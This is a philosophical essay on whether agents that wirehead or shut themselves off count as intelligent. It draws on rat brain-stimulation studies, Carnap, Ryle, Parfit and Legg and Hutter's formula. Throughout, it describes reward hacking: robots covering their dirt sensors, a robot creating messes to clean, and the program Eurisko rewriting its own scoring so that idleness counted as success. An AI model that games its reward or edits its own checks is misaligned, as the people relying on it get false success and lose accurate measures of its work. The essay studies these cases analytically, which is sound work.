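# Can an agent that switches itself off or wireheads be called intelligent?

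## The question and the terms it needs

Engineers usually build an artificial agent to do well on some measure, such as a game score or a signal from a sensor. Sometimes the agent can do well on the measure without doing the work it is meant to track. The agent may tamper with the measuring device, which researchers call wireheading, or it may switch itself off so that it can incur no further penalties. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether an agent that does either of these things is intelligent, and the answer depends heavily on how one defines intelligence.

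Suppose an office has two cleaning robots. Each has a dirt sensor and loses a point whenever the sensor registers a mess. The first robot tapes over its sensor and rests in a corner for the rest of the day. The second switches itself off. Neither loses another point, and the office stays dirty. The first robot is a slightly changed version of an example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper on accidents in machine learning. In the original example, the robot closes its eyes and never cleans anything up.

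Some people think both robots are stupid because neither did its job, and tape does not clean a floor. Others reply that each robot solved the problem its designers set, since only points counted and neither robot will lose any more. The Future of Life Institute (2016), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, expressed both reactions in one paragraph. It called the search for loopholes a "perfectly fair and valid strategy" for a system trained to maximise reward, and then called a robot that shuts off its visual sensors "clearly a false success".

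The strategy is valid by the score and the success is false by the state of the floor, so the two remarks don't contradict each other. Amodei and colleagues similarly note that a flaw in the reward is part of how the world works from the agent's side, while exploiting it defeats the designer's purpose. But neither remark settles whether the robot is intelligent, because neither specifies which standard intelligence has to meet. A footnote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* comes closer to an answer. It says that an agent whose only goal is to maximise expected reward may wirehead, and that it may never become superintelligent because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. But that weakness comes from the missing self-model, and a robot that understood itself very well could still use the tape.

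### The robot in formal terms

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in response to it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) applies the term to people, animals and even plants. The environment is everything the agent acts on and receives information from. For the robot, this includes the floor, the people who spill coffee on it, and the dirt sensor, which is a physical object the robot can reach. In the standard picture, the agent and the environment take turns, with the agent acting and the environment returning an observation. The history is the record of these exchanges so far.

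Reward is a number the agent receives at each step, meant to show how well it is doing. Our robots receive minus one for a registered mess and zero otherwise. The intended task is what the designer wanted the reward to stand for, in this case a clean office.

A utility function assigns each possible outcome or history a number for how good it is by the agent's own standard. Hibbard treats reward as one special form of utility, in which the environment supplies the numbers. A robot whose utility function instead counted the messes on the floor, seen or unseen, would gain nothing from the tape. A utility function can represent an agent's preferences only if they are complete (the agent can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (they never run in a circle). A robot that prefers mopping to sweeping, sweeping to dusting and dusting to mopping has no best option.

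A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means. Mopping is presumably a means. Someone who watches the robot mop for a month still cannot tell whether its final goal is a clean floor or a good score, because until the tape is available, a robot with either goal would mop.

Agents rarely know how an action will turn out, so they need some way to compare their options. The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that cleaning has an 80% chance of a quiet day, on which the sensor registers 5 messes before the robot gets to them, and a 20% chance of a busy day with 20. The expected reward is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−20) = −8. The tape has a 90% chance of holding, for a reward of 0, and a 10% chance of falling off and exposing the robot to a filthy office, for a reward of −30. Its expected reward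 is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−30) = −3, which is better than cleaning. Switching off scores 0, which is better than both, provided that we count the hours after shutdown as zeros. That is a choice, because a robot that is off receives no reward at all. If we instead score the three options by the messes left on the floor, cleaning is easily the best.

Hibbard's rational agent does this kind of calculation for every future it considers possible. It multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, then takes the action with the highest expected total.

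### Where the word "wireheading" comes from

The wire in "wireheading" was originally a real one, an electrode implanted in the brain. At McGill University in Montreal in the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds was studying a region of the rat brain involved in sleep. *James Olds*, Thompson's (1999) memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, recounts how he tested a newly implanted electrode by giving a rat brief shocks with a hand-held button. The rat kept going back to the spot where it had received the last one. The electrode turned out to have missed its target. In a later test, the experimenters starved a rat for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at both ends and brain stimulation halfway down one arm. The rat stopped at the halfway point every time and never went on to the food.

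Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let the animals stimulate themselves, in an experiment published as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954). They implanted electrodes at various sites in the brains of 15 rats and put each rat in a box with a lever. For three hours at a time, each press sent a current through the electrode. They then turned the current off for 30 minutes. They divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed the lever at least once (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*).

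The best results came from four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, which reproduces the figures, these rats responded in 75% to 92% of intervals with the current on and in 6% to 21% with it off. Two rats with electrodes at another site, the medial geniculate, never responded with the current on but responded in 21% to 31% of intervals with it off. The samples were tiny, with only one rat at several sites, but the gap in the septal group is hard to attribute to chance.

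*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports hourly counts of pedal presses by rats, drawn from a larger body of work. Rats that received no current pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, largely because it sat in front of the only opening in the box, and at most five times an hour after that. With a rewarding current, the rate rose to at least 200 an hour, and it reached 7,000 at the most effective brain site. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats would also cross an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and they endured more pain to get there than rats deprived of food for 24 hours would endure to reach a meal.

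The rats were able to learn. In a maze with brain stimulation at the end, their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on day one and 12 seconds on day four, although they had not yet received any current that day. They could also stop. When the experimenter cut the current to the first rat in the lever box, it pressed about seven more times and then went to sleep, according to Olds's description, which Thompson quotes. The rats were competent at getting stimulation, but their behaviour strikes people as foolish because they wanted it so much more than food.

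Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), writes that self-stimulation ended all interest in food, water and sleep and led to an early death. The 1958 article supports a weaker claim. Olds found that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept stimulating themselves for as long as they physically could, but the rat in the 26-hour example slept when it was exhausted. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down a great deal when they had access to the pedal around the clock.

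The science-fiction writer Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in 1969 for people with such a wire in their own heads, and AI researchers later borrowed the word for machines. For a machine, wireheading means interfering with the mechanism that measures or delivers reward instead of achieving what the reward stands for. The robot with the tape does this. Wireheading is one kind of reward hacking, which means scoring highly in any way the designer did not intend. The textbook section *Social Impact* describes another kind, in which a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes makes messes to clean. Its sensor works perfectly, so it is reward hacking without wireheading. Usage varies in borderline cases. Amodei and colleagues reserve "wireheading" for tampering with the implementation of the reward, and classify the robot that closes its eyes as a case of imperfect perception.

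Machines that wirehead are also less like the rats than the shared word suggests. Olds and Milner fitted the electrodes and supplied the lever, so the rat only had to press it. A machine may have to discover how its reward works and find a way to reach it, which could take a good deal of skill.

### Staying on and switching off

A robot that wireheads by putting tape over its sensor keeps running. It still takes in information, and it can put the tape back if it falls off or avoid someone who wants to remove it. We could also test it on a new problem. Self-termination is an act by which an agent ends its own operation for good, so afterwards there is no running agent to test. The wireheading robot can go on collecting whatever its altered sensor delivers. A robot that has switched itself off collects nothing, so its choice can only be justified by what it avoided or by some goal that its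 absence serves.

Real systems do not always fit clearly into either category, switching themselves off or wireheading. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko, a program that could rewrite its own rules to make discoveries. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's account of leaving it on overnight and often finding it "dead" in the morning because it had decided to "commit suicide and shut itself off". Eurisko had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as highly as making new discoveries, and then met the new standard by doing nothing for the rest of the night. Since Lenat often found it in this state, it must have gone back to work in between, so the shutdown was not permanent. Yampolskiy counts it as wireheading because the program changed its own standard of success. Lenat's remedy fits that reading, since he moved the code that scored the program to a place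 where the program could not edit it.

### How to judge a definition of intelligence

There is no agreed definition of intelligence to apply to the robots. Legg and Hutter (2007) write in *Universal Intelligence* that "nobody really knows what intelligence is". According to *Paper Summary*, a review of their work, they collected 71 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They then proposed their own, which is roughly the ability to achieve goals in many different environments.

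In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) approaches the disagreement with a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar dispute over the word "probability". The method, called explication, replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that is useful in science. On this view, we can ask whether a definition of intelligence is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is true. Carnap gave four criteria for judging how satisfactory a definition is.

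Similarity to ordinary use comes first. Defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres would be exact and simple but useless, because nobody uses the word that way. But the match does not have to be close. People once counted whales as fish, and zoologists adopted a narrower concept that leaves whales out and serves biology better. Carnap asked only that the new concept be usable in most of the cases where people had used the old one, and he allowed "considerable differences".

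The second criterion is exactness. Chen faults a dictionary definition of intelligence as the ability "to understand and learn well" because "understand" is about as unclear as "intelligence". The third criterion, fruitfulness, means that the concept helps us state general laws. For intelligence, Chen looks at whether researchers can test for it with reasonable resources, and whether an agent that does better on the test also tends to do better in similar situations outside it. The fourth, simplicity, matters least and mainly serves to choose between concepts that do equally well on the other three.

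Meeting one of these criteria can make it harder to meet another. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. This gave researchers something they could quantify and use to make predictions, but it excluded infants, cats and anyone who cannot read the questions. Boring knowingly accepted this narrowness. Chen is less willing to accept it in a definition that has to cover both humans and machines, and argues that a serious failure on any one of the four criteria makes a definition inadequate.

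Suppose a definition implies that the robot with the tape is highly intelligent, and this strikes us as absurd. That counts against the definition under similarity, but it is one case, and a few such cases are acceptable if the definition handles most others well and supports good predictions. The same fault across a wide range of ordinary cases would be much more serious. We could patch the definition by adding a clause that success through a covered sensor does not count, but we would then have to say exactly which successes do count, and the definition would be longer and probably no better at predicting anything.

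The robots are also hard to use as a test because similarity measures how well a definition fits the way people already use the word, and people disagree about the robots. A definition that counts the first robot as intelligent will sound strange to one camp and obvious to the other. The two camps may even have different concepts in mind. Carnap concluded that this had happened with "probability", which some scholars used for the degree to which evidence supports a claim and others for how often something happens in the long run. He also concluded that no broader concept covered both. Chen hopes to avoid a similar split over intelligence, arguing that "more intelligent" should mean the same thing whether we are comparing two people or two machines.

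## Intelligent agents and intelligent acts

People who disagree about the two cleaning robots may be judging different things. "Intelligent" can describe a lasting capacity, which a person keeps while asleep, or a single act, such as a clever chess move. We can also ask whether an agent is still intelligent after it has acted. These judgments often differ. A strong chess player who blunders away a queen has made a stupid move but is still a strong player. Someone who drinks a bottle of whisky to win a large bet may have been thinking clearly when they accepted it, but will not be an hour later.

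The robot that switches itself off is certainly not intelligent afterwards, but neither is a robot that someone else unplugs, and nobody would conclude that the unplugged robot had been stupid. The robot with the tape can still plan as well as it ever could. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau make a similar point about an ideal agent that rewrites its own inputs to get the maximum reward. They compare it to a human drug user but note that, unlike the human, it keeps its capacity to reason and receive information. We therefore learn little from an agent's later state about whether its choice was intelligent, and we need another way to judge the act.

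### Ryle on intelligent performance

In *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) distinguishes performing well from being intelligent. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but we don't call either of them intelligent. They only meet a standard, whereas an intelligent agent applies one. It is ready to notice and correct its mistakes, improve on what worked, and learn from the example of others.

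Ryle argues against the view that an act is intelligent because the agent thought it through first. Thinking something through is itself an activity that people do well or badly, so on this view it would need an earlier piece of intelligent thinking to make it intelligent, and so on without end. People also do many things intelligently without being able to state the rules. A witty person, for example, can make good jokes and spot bad ones but has no recipe to offer. Ryle concludes that what separates sensible acts from silly ones is "not their parentage but their procedure".

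On this account, a skill is a disposition, meaning that it consists in what the agent would do under various conditions. Glass is brittle even if nobody ever hits it, because it would shatter if someone did. Unlike brittleness, which shows itself in only one way, a skill can show itself in indefinitely many. Ryle imagines a soldier who hits the bull's-eye. To find out whether this was luck, we would check whether he can do it again when the wind strengthens or the target moves. We would also consider his past record, his explanations and the advice he gives the man next to him. A drunk who stumbles on a brilliant chess move gets no credit for it if most of his other moves break the rules and he cannot explain what this one was for.

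An intelligent act, then, has to draw on a capacity that the agent has at the time, though an agent with the capacity can still act stupidly. The account does not require the agent to keep the capacity afterwards. It is rather loose, since Ryle says only that a "modest assemblage" of varied performances is usually enough to show that someone has a skill. By Carnap's criteria, it is close to ordinary use but not very exact.

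### The ultimate machine

In 1952 Marvin Minsky, later a pioneer of AI, designed a box with a single switch while he was a graduate student at Bell Labs. When someone turns the box on, a lever comes out, turns the switch off and goes back inside. Minsky called this the "ultimate machine". His mentor Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built versions of it and kept one on his desk. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke saw it there and found it "unspeakably sinister". Anyone can turn the box back on, so strictly speaking it does not terminate itself.

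The box does its one task very well, but on Ryle's account it is no more intelligent than the clock. If we moved the switch a few inches to the left, the lever would push at the empty space where the switch used to be, and would still do so on the hundredth attempt. Ryle reserves the word "intelligent" for the people responsible for what the clock and the seal do, and for the box those people are Minsky and Shannon.

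A different box might peel off the tape when we tape its switch down, and pull out its own plug when we take the switch away. It still only turns itself off, but it finds new ways to do so when the old ones fail. Most people would probably say it has some intelligence. If so, the original box is unintelligent because it is rigid, not because it switches itself off.

### Mistakes and correct calculations

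An agent can also destroy itself by accident. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. He uses the example to show that an agent with an inaccurate model of the world will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading.

This would be a terrible outcome by the agent's own standard, but it need not be a stupid act. Ryle distinguishes stupidity from ignorance, and pointing the object at its wet hair was sensible given what the agent believed. We would call the agent unlucky if someone had disguised the pistol as a hair dryer, but we would be less forgiving if the agent had overlooked a box of bullets next to it. Ryle observes that we often deplore someone's ignorance only because stupidity led to it. If the agent overlooked the bullets, its intelligence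 failed in working out what was on the table, rather than in choosing what to do.

If we again count the hours after shutdown as zeros, the second cleaning robot, by contrast, correctly worked out the expected reward of each option and chose the best one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) similarly prove that an ideal agent that knows its environment seeks its own death when its rewards range from −1 to 0.

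For Ryle, whether the shutdown was intelligent depends on what the robot would have done in other circumstances, because it could go through the same correct calculation by rote every morning. For example, its designers might have given it a point for every clean hour, or deducted 50 points for switching off. If the robot would then have stayed on, and if it would have caught a mistake in its arithmetic, its shutdown was an intelligent act. If it would have shut down regardless, it is like Minsky's box, except that it also does a calculation that has no effect on what it does. We can still find out after the robot has shut down, by looking at its record or testing an identical robot.

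A critic who cares about the floor will still object that the robot was applying the wrong standard. Ryle distinguishes agents that apply a standard from those that merely meet one, but he leaves open which standard a robot should apply. He describes an intelligent agent as "trying to get things right", and his examples are mostly marksmen, surgeons and chess players, for whom it is fairly clear what getting things right means.

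### The man who took the drug

The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case in which someone damages his own mind for a good reason. He called it "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", after Thomas Schelling, who wrote about the strategy of threats. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open his safe. He threatens to start shooting the man's children one by one unless he gets the gold inside within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. Handing over the gold might not save anyone, because the robber may kill the family to stop them from describing his getaway car. Refusing is no better, because he may well kill one child to show that he is serious.

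The man drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. Soon he is reeling about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and so wants them killed. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber cannot get the safe open. The robber also has less reason to kill someone who seems unlikely to write down the robber's number plate. The man might hurt himself or his children, but he has no gun, and this risk is small compared with the risk that the robber would have killed them all.

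Parfit concludes that taking the drug was rational and that what the man does under its influence is irrational. Much the same holds for intelligence. Taking the drug was intelligent because the man, with only minutes to act, remembered a relevant book and saw how to apply it to a situation he had never been in. His ravings are not intelligent, even though they help to save him. Ryle discusses a clown who trips and tumbles just as a clumsy person does, but on purpose and after much rehearsal, so his tumbles show skill. The man's ravings would have been like the clown's tumbles if he had only pretended to be mad, but he really took the drug, so they are like the clumsy person's.

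The philosopher David Gauthier does not separate the choice from its results in this way. He argued that if being trustworthy is in our interests, it is rational to act on that disposition, even when we know that keeping a particular promise will be worse for us. The same reasoning might make the ravings rational, since they come from a state it was rational to enter. Parfit (2001) disagrees and holds that it can be rational to give ourselves a disposition but irrational to act on it.

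The robbery is an awkward test of this dispute because the ravings turn out to be useful. In another of Parfit's examples, the later act is a disaster. Two people share a desert island, and one has enslaved the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave openly makes himself into someone who always ignores threats, so that threatening him becomes pointless. This is a sensible decision because it will probably free him. But the other man forgets, and threatens to set off his bomb unless the slave gives him a coconut. The slave knows that the threat is real but refuses, and they both die. It is hard to see how the refusal could be sensible just because the original decision was.

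### The Simpleton Gambit

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) consider a change like the one the drug causes in the robbery, except that it is permanent. Their agents closely resemble AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent, but can also modify their own code. In the Simpleton Gambit, the agent can get a very high reward if it replaces its program with a trivial one. The "simpleton" program in the companion paper on delusion takes the same action at every step and always picks itself as the next program to run, so the agent cannot change back. Orseau and Ring call agents "mortal" when they can change their code so much that they can no longer optimise their utility function. In this sense, an agent that becomes a simpleton has died, even though a program is still running.

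LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that a utility-maximising agent accepts the offer because accepting is worth more than anything else it could do. The agent predicts what would happen with the simpleton in charge and scores that future by its current utility function, so it does not matter that the simpleton will be unable to appreciate the result.

Suppose an agent adds up its rewards over the next 1,000 steps, with a maximum of 1 per step. If it expects an average of 0.6 from carrying on as it is, it expects a total of 600. A simpleton that receives the maximum at every step collects 1,000, so the agent should accept the offer if it is sure the offer is genuine. But an agent that accepts a false offer does very badly, because a simpleton can't do anything to recover. Suppose it would get nothing. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the offer is genuine, accepting is worth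 only 500 and it should decline. It should accept only if it puts the chance above 60%.

Orseau and Ring compare four kinds of agents with different utility functions. A high reward in itself would tempt only one of them. The last column of the table follows from the agents' definitions, assuming the agent knows the offer is genuine.

| Agent | What it counts as utility | An offer it should accept |
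|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives at each step | More total reward than it could earn itself |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a set goal once, with the value halving at each step of delay | Reaching the goal sooner than it could by its own efforts |
| Prediction-seeking | Each observation that it predicts correctly | A future that is easier to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many theories about its environment as possible | More informative observations than it could find itself |

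Whether an agent gives up its intelligence depends as much on the terms of the offer as on the type of agent. In a simple case from Ring and Orseau, an agent can give itself full reward for as long as it keeps its program, but gets none if it becomes a simpleton. The best policy for a reward-maximising agent is then to guard its program, exactly as an agent that cared only about survival would. Under other terms, the same reasoning leads it to give up its intelligence.

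### An urgent desire to be stupid

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. One of the exceptions he mentions is a more extreme agent, which wants to lose its intelligence for its own sake. He remarks that an intelligent mind with "an urgent desire to be stupid" might not stay intelligent for long.

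Bostrom presents this as a "dynamical" constraint on minds that can modify themselves, so it concerns what happens to them over time. A mind can be highly intelligent and want to be stupid until it becomes stupid. He contrasts this constraint with the possibility that a very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for very complex motivations. In that case, the system could not have those motivations even for a moment.

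Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Suppose two minds want to be stupid, and one finds a reliable method within hours while the other keeps failing for twenty years. The first is better at finding means to its ends, so it stays intelligent for a much shorter time. A search for intelligent minds with this desire would therefore mostly find ones that are bad at fulfilling it.

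### Can an act destroy the capacity it uses?

One might still object that an act cannot exercise a capacity that it destroys. Some of Ryle's remarks seem to support this. He writes that an agent engaged in an intelligent practice "is still learning" and that each performance teaches it how to do better, but a robot that has switched itself off will never do better.

The objection is wrong as a general claim about dispositions. A pane of glass shows its brittleness by shattering, which destroys the pane. Admittedly, brittleness is a tendency to be destroyed and intelligence is not, so a skill is a fairer comparison. A pianist might permanently ruin her hands in a single performance of a very demanding piece, and it could still be the best performance of her life.

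Ryle's point about learning does not rule out an intelligent final act either. He says that in intelligent practices "one performance is modified by its predecessors", and a last act has predecessors. If an intelligent act also needed successors, a chess player who died of a heart attack just after a brilliant move would not have played it intelligently. An agent is ready to correct a mistake if it would do so on noticing one, and a robot can be ready in this sense until it presses the switch.

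The objection does have some force when an act takes time. If the man in Parfit's story had needed to out-argue the robber after drinking the drug, his plan would have been bad, because it relied on an ability he had just given up. An agent also has more reason to check before an irreversible act, because it cannot correct a mistake afterwards. If it accepted the offer in the Simpleton Gambit without checking that it was genuine, when it could easily have done so, it acted stupidly even if the reward arrived.

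## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

*What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes advantages that come from an agent's body or surroundings. Better wheels let a cleaning robot clean more floor, and a smaller office is easier to clean, but neither makes the robot more intelligent.

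McCarthy denies that whether a machine is intelligent is a yes-or-no question. He thinks that intelligence involves many mechanisms, and that researchers know how to build only some of them. A program that does a task very well using only the mechanisms they understand should count as "somewhat intelligent". On this view, we would ask how much computation the robot used to find the tape or the off switch, and whether that computation helped it achieve a goal.

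Definitions of intelligence in terms of goals are much more common in AI than in psychology. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, list 18 definitions by AI researchers, and half of them use the word "goal". Only two of the 35 definitions by psychologists do, though several others mention an objective or an end. Legg and Hutter themselves define intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their definition doesn't mention learning, planning or reasoning because an agent without these capacities would fail in many environments. Requiring a wide range of environments excludes specialized systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If the rules of chess had changed, Deep Blue would have been useless without help from its engineers.

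### The formula

To turn this into mathematics, Legg and Hutter needed a way to tell an agent its goal. They could not assume that it understands language, so they chose to reward desired behaviour, as people do with dogs. In a narrow sense, the agent's goal is always to collect reward. But the environment determines what earns it, which might be winning a game in one environment and solving a puzzle in another.

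The formula gives each agent π a score, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Since no reward is below 0, V lies between 0 and 1.

K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long string of random digits almost certainly has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the string will produce it.

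The term 2^(−K) is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so an environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8 and one with a 10-bit program 1/1024. Simple environments therefore dominate the score. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favour agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the observations.

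Legg and Hutter illustrate the principle with a game. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" You get the note if you answer yes and lose it if you answer no. By the thirteenth note you have worked this out, so you say yes, and the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots you. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter still call yes the most intelligent answer, given what you knew. Their measure gives more weight to the game without the gun, because its program is shorter, so players who say yes score higher overall.

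No program can compute K for every environment, so the formula is a definition rather than a usable test. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating it by testing the agent in a large sample of environments. AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score.

### A toy example

The real sum has infinitely many terms, but this toy example has only three environments. Their shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, far shorter than any real environment would need, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The first is a guessing game, the second an office that needs cleaning, and the third a maze. In the office, the robot can reach the sensor that determines its reward. As in Legg and Hutter's formula, rewards are never negative, so a clean reading gives a positive reward and a dirty one gives zero.

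| Agent | Game (1/2) | Office (1/4) | Maze (1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task everywhere | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| Wireheads in the office, scored by reward | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| Wireheads in the office, scored by the intended task | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| Switches itself off at once everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first score, for example, is 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.6 = 0.525. A perfect agent would score 0.875.

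The two middle rows describe the same robot, with the same wiring, plans and behaviour. It is more intelligent than the honest worker if we score it by reward, and less intelligent if we score it by the state of the floor.

The last row depends on when the agent switches itself off. An agent that earned its 0.6 in every environment and then shut down would score 0.525, the same as one that kept running, because V is a total, with no bonus for still running at the end. The score of exactly 0 also depends on using only three environments. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the full sum includes an environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Even an agent that does nothing therefore scores above 0.

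### Whose goal counts?

We can score the robot by its own goal, by the goal that the reward signal encodes, or by the tester's goal, and there are definitions of intelligence for each. In Legg and Hutter's collection, the psychologist Robert Sternberg defines intelligence as "skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain", which scores the agent by its own goals. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told AIhub that an agent with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". The psychologist Howard Gardner judges the agent by other people's standards, since he requires it to solve problems or create products that a culture values.

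If we measure success by the robot's own goal, we need to know that goal before we can judge the tape. The tape is a complete success for a robot whose final goal is a low count of registered messes, but it does nothing for a robot whose final goal is a clean floor. The second robot would be making a mistake if it used the tape. Likewise, switching off is a success for a robot whose only goal is to avoid penalties, and usually a failure for one whose goal is a clean floor. But a robot that leaks oil and makes more mess than it removes could serve the goal of a clean floor very well by shutting down.

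If the reward signal defines success, applying the tape succeeds, whatever the robot's goal was. An ideal reward maximiser that knew about the tape would therefore use it. Legg and Hutter's formula defines success by reward, and strictly speaking it has no separate category for wireheading. It treats anything that turns actions into observations and rewards as an environment, so an office in which tape earns full reward is an environment where the task is to apply tape.

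Legg and Hutter acknowledge that their framework would become "meaningless" if the agent had complete control over its rewards, since a perfect agent could always give itself the maximum reward. They compare this to humans taking drugs. A more accurate model, they suggest, would include a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. This would help only if the agent could not tamper with the goal system. Our robot's dirt sensor, for example, already interprets the state of the floor, but the robot has covered it with tape.

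Whether switching off earns an agent more reward than continuing depends on where zero sits on the reward scale. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, compare two slot machines. A player should never quit one that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately quit one that always pays between −1 and 0. Subtracting a dollar from every payout doesn't change the best choice for a player who knows the machine and has to keep playing, but it reverses the best choice for a player who can leave. The robots in the toy example are like players at the first machine, whereas the two original cleaning robots were like players at the second because they could only lose points.

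If the tester's goal is the one that counts, both robots fail, because the tester wanted a clean office. But a security team might ask a robot to find a way to fool the sensor, and then the tape would be the right solution. A fire inspector might want to see whether an overheating robot shuts itself down. It is odd that the same robot, doing the same thing for the same reasons, should become more intelligent because a different person is testing it.

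This reading also does not distinguish inability from unwillingness. A robot that worked elsewhere but achieved nothing in the office would score 0.375, the same as the wireheader, whether it had switched itself off there or tried its best to clean. Legg and Hutter note a related problem with animals. A tester can't explain a task to a rat, so a bad result may mean that the rat couldn't solve the task or that it never found out what the task was. A robot that has only ever received a number from a dirt sensor is in much the same position.

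People who test real AI systems have good reason to judge them by the intended task, since they want to know whether the systems will do useful work. But an agent can be intelligent without being useful, like a bright employee who spends the day on private projects. If we want to know how well an agent can find ways to achieve goals, its own goal seems to be the right one to judge it by, though it is hard to find out what that goal is.

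### The stone that wants to lie still

If we judge an agent by its own goals and may attribute any goal we like to it, we can count almost anything as successful. A stone that is said to want to lie still achieves this almost always, wherever it is. A chess program that keeps losing also succeeds if we say that it wanted to lose. In the same way, a robot that has switched itself off achieves the goal of staying off until someone switches it back on.

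Requiring success in a wide range of environments would not exclude the stone, which already has that but lacks a range of goals. In Legg and Hutter's measure, what earns reward varies from one environment to the next, and a stone would earn nothing in most environments that require it to act. This excludes the stone only by setting the goals from outside, so it doesn't help someone who wants to judge an agent by its own goals.

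We might instead ask how hard the goal is to achieve. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) observe that an organism with simple goals and a stable environment can thrive on simple strategies. They call this the "Resilient Idiot" approach and give nematode worms and stationary shellfish as examples. Legg and Hutter likewise describe a very complex environment that is easy because it always gives the maximum reward, even to an agent that does nothing. They suggest that a problem is hard when its simplest good solution is complex.

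By this standard, lying still is about as easy as a goal can be. Switching off is usually almost as easy, because it takes one press of a button, but it would be harder if the robot had to get past a locked panel and a guard who kept turning it back on. Wireheading can also be hard if the agent has to work out where its reward comes from and how to reach it, though staying in that state may then take very little effort. Under this reply, then, both acts can be intelligent, and more so the harder they are to carry out. But this doesn't settle whether the agent had the goal in the first place. A boulder that rolls down a mountain along a complicated path has not solved a hard problem, because it had no goal of reaching the bottom.

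### When does something have a goal?

Sutton raised this problem about McCarthy's definition in a 2016 essay, asking whether a thermostat is trying to achieve a goal. According to *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on the essay, Sutton took his answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett holds that whether a system has a goal depends on the stance an observer takes towards it, and that there is no further fact about whether it "really" has one. A house's residents do best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. Sutton's criterion, as given in mkschleg's *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, is that a goal-achieving system is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms".

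The stone fails this test. Saying that it wants to lie still helps us predict nothing that we could not predict from its weight, and if we roll it to one side, it does not try to return. The chess program that supposedly wants to lose also fails if it sometimes happens to reach a winning position and does nothing to spoil it.

It is doubtful whether even a thermostat has a goal. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that one mechanism accounts for everything a thermostat does. The switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70, and we can explain this without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. Minsky's original box is similar, because its lever always makes the same movement. The improved box, which peels off tape and pulls out its own plug, is harder to explain this way. Its movements have little in common except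 that they all end with the box off, so it helps to know that this is its goal.

The robot with the tape does well on Sutton's criterion. If we suppose it wants a low count, we can predict that it will cover the sensor with something else when the tape runs out. If it left the sensor bare instead, the prediction would be wrong, and we would have to reconsider what the robot wanted, or whether it wanted anything.

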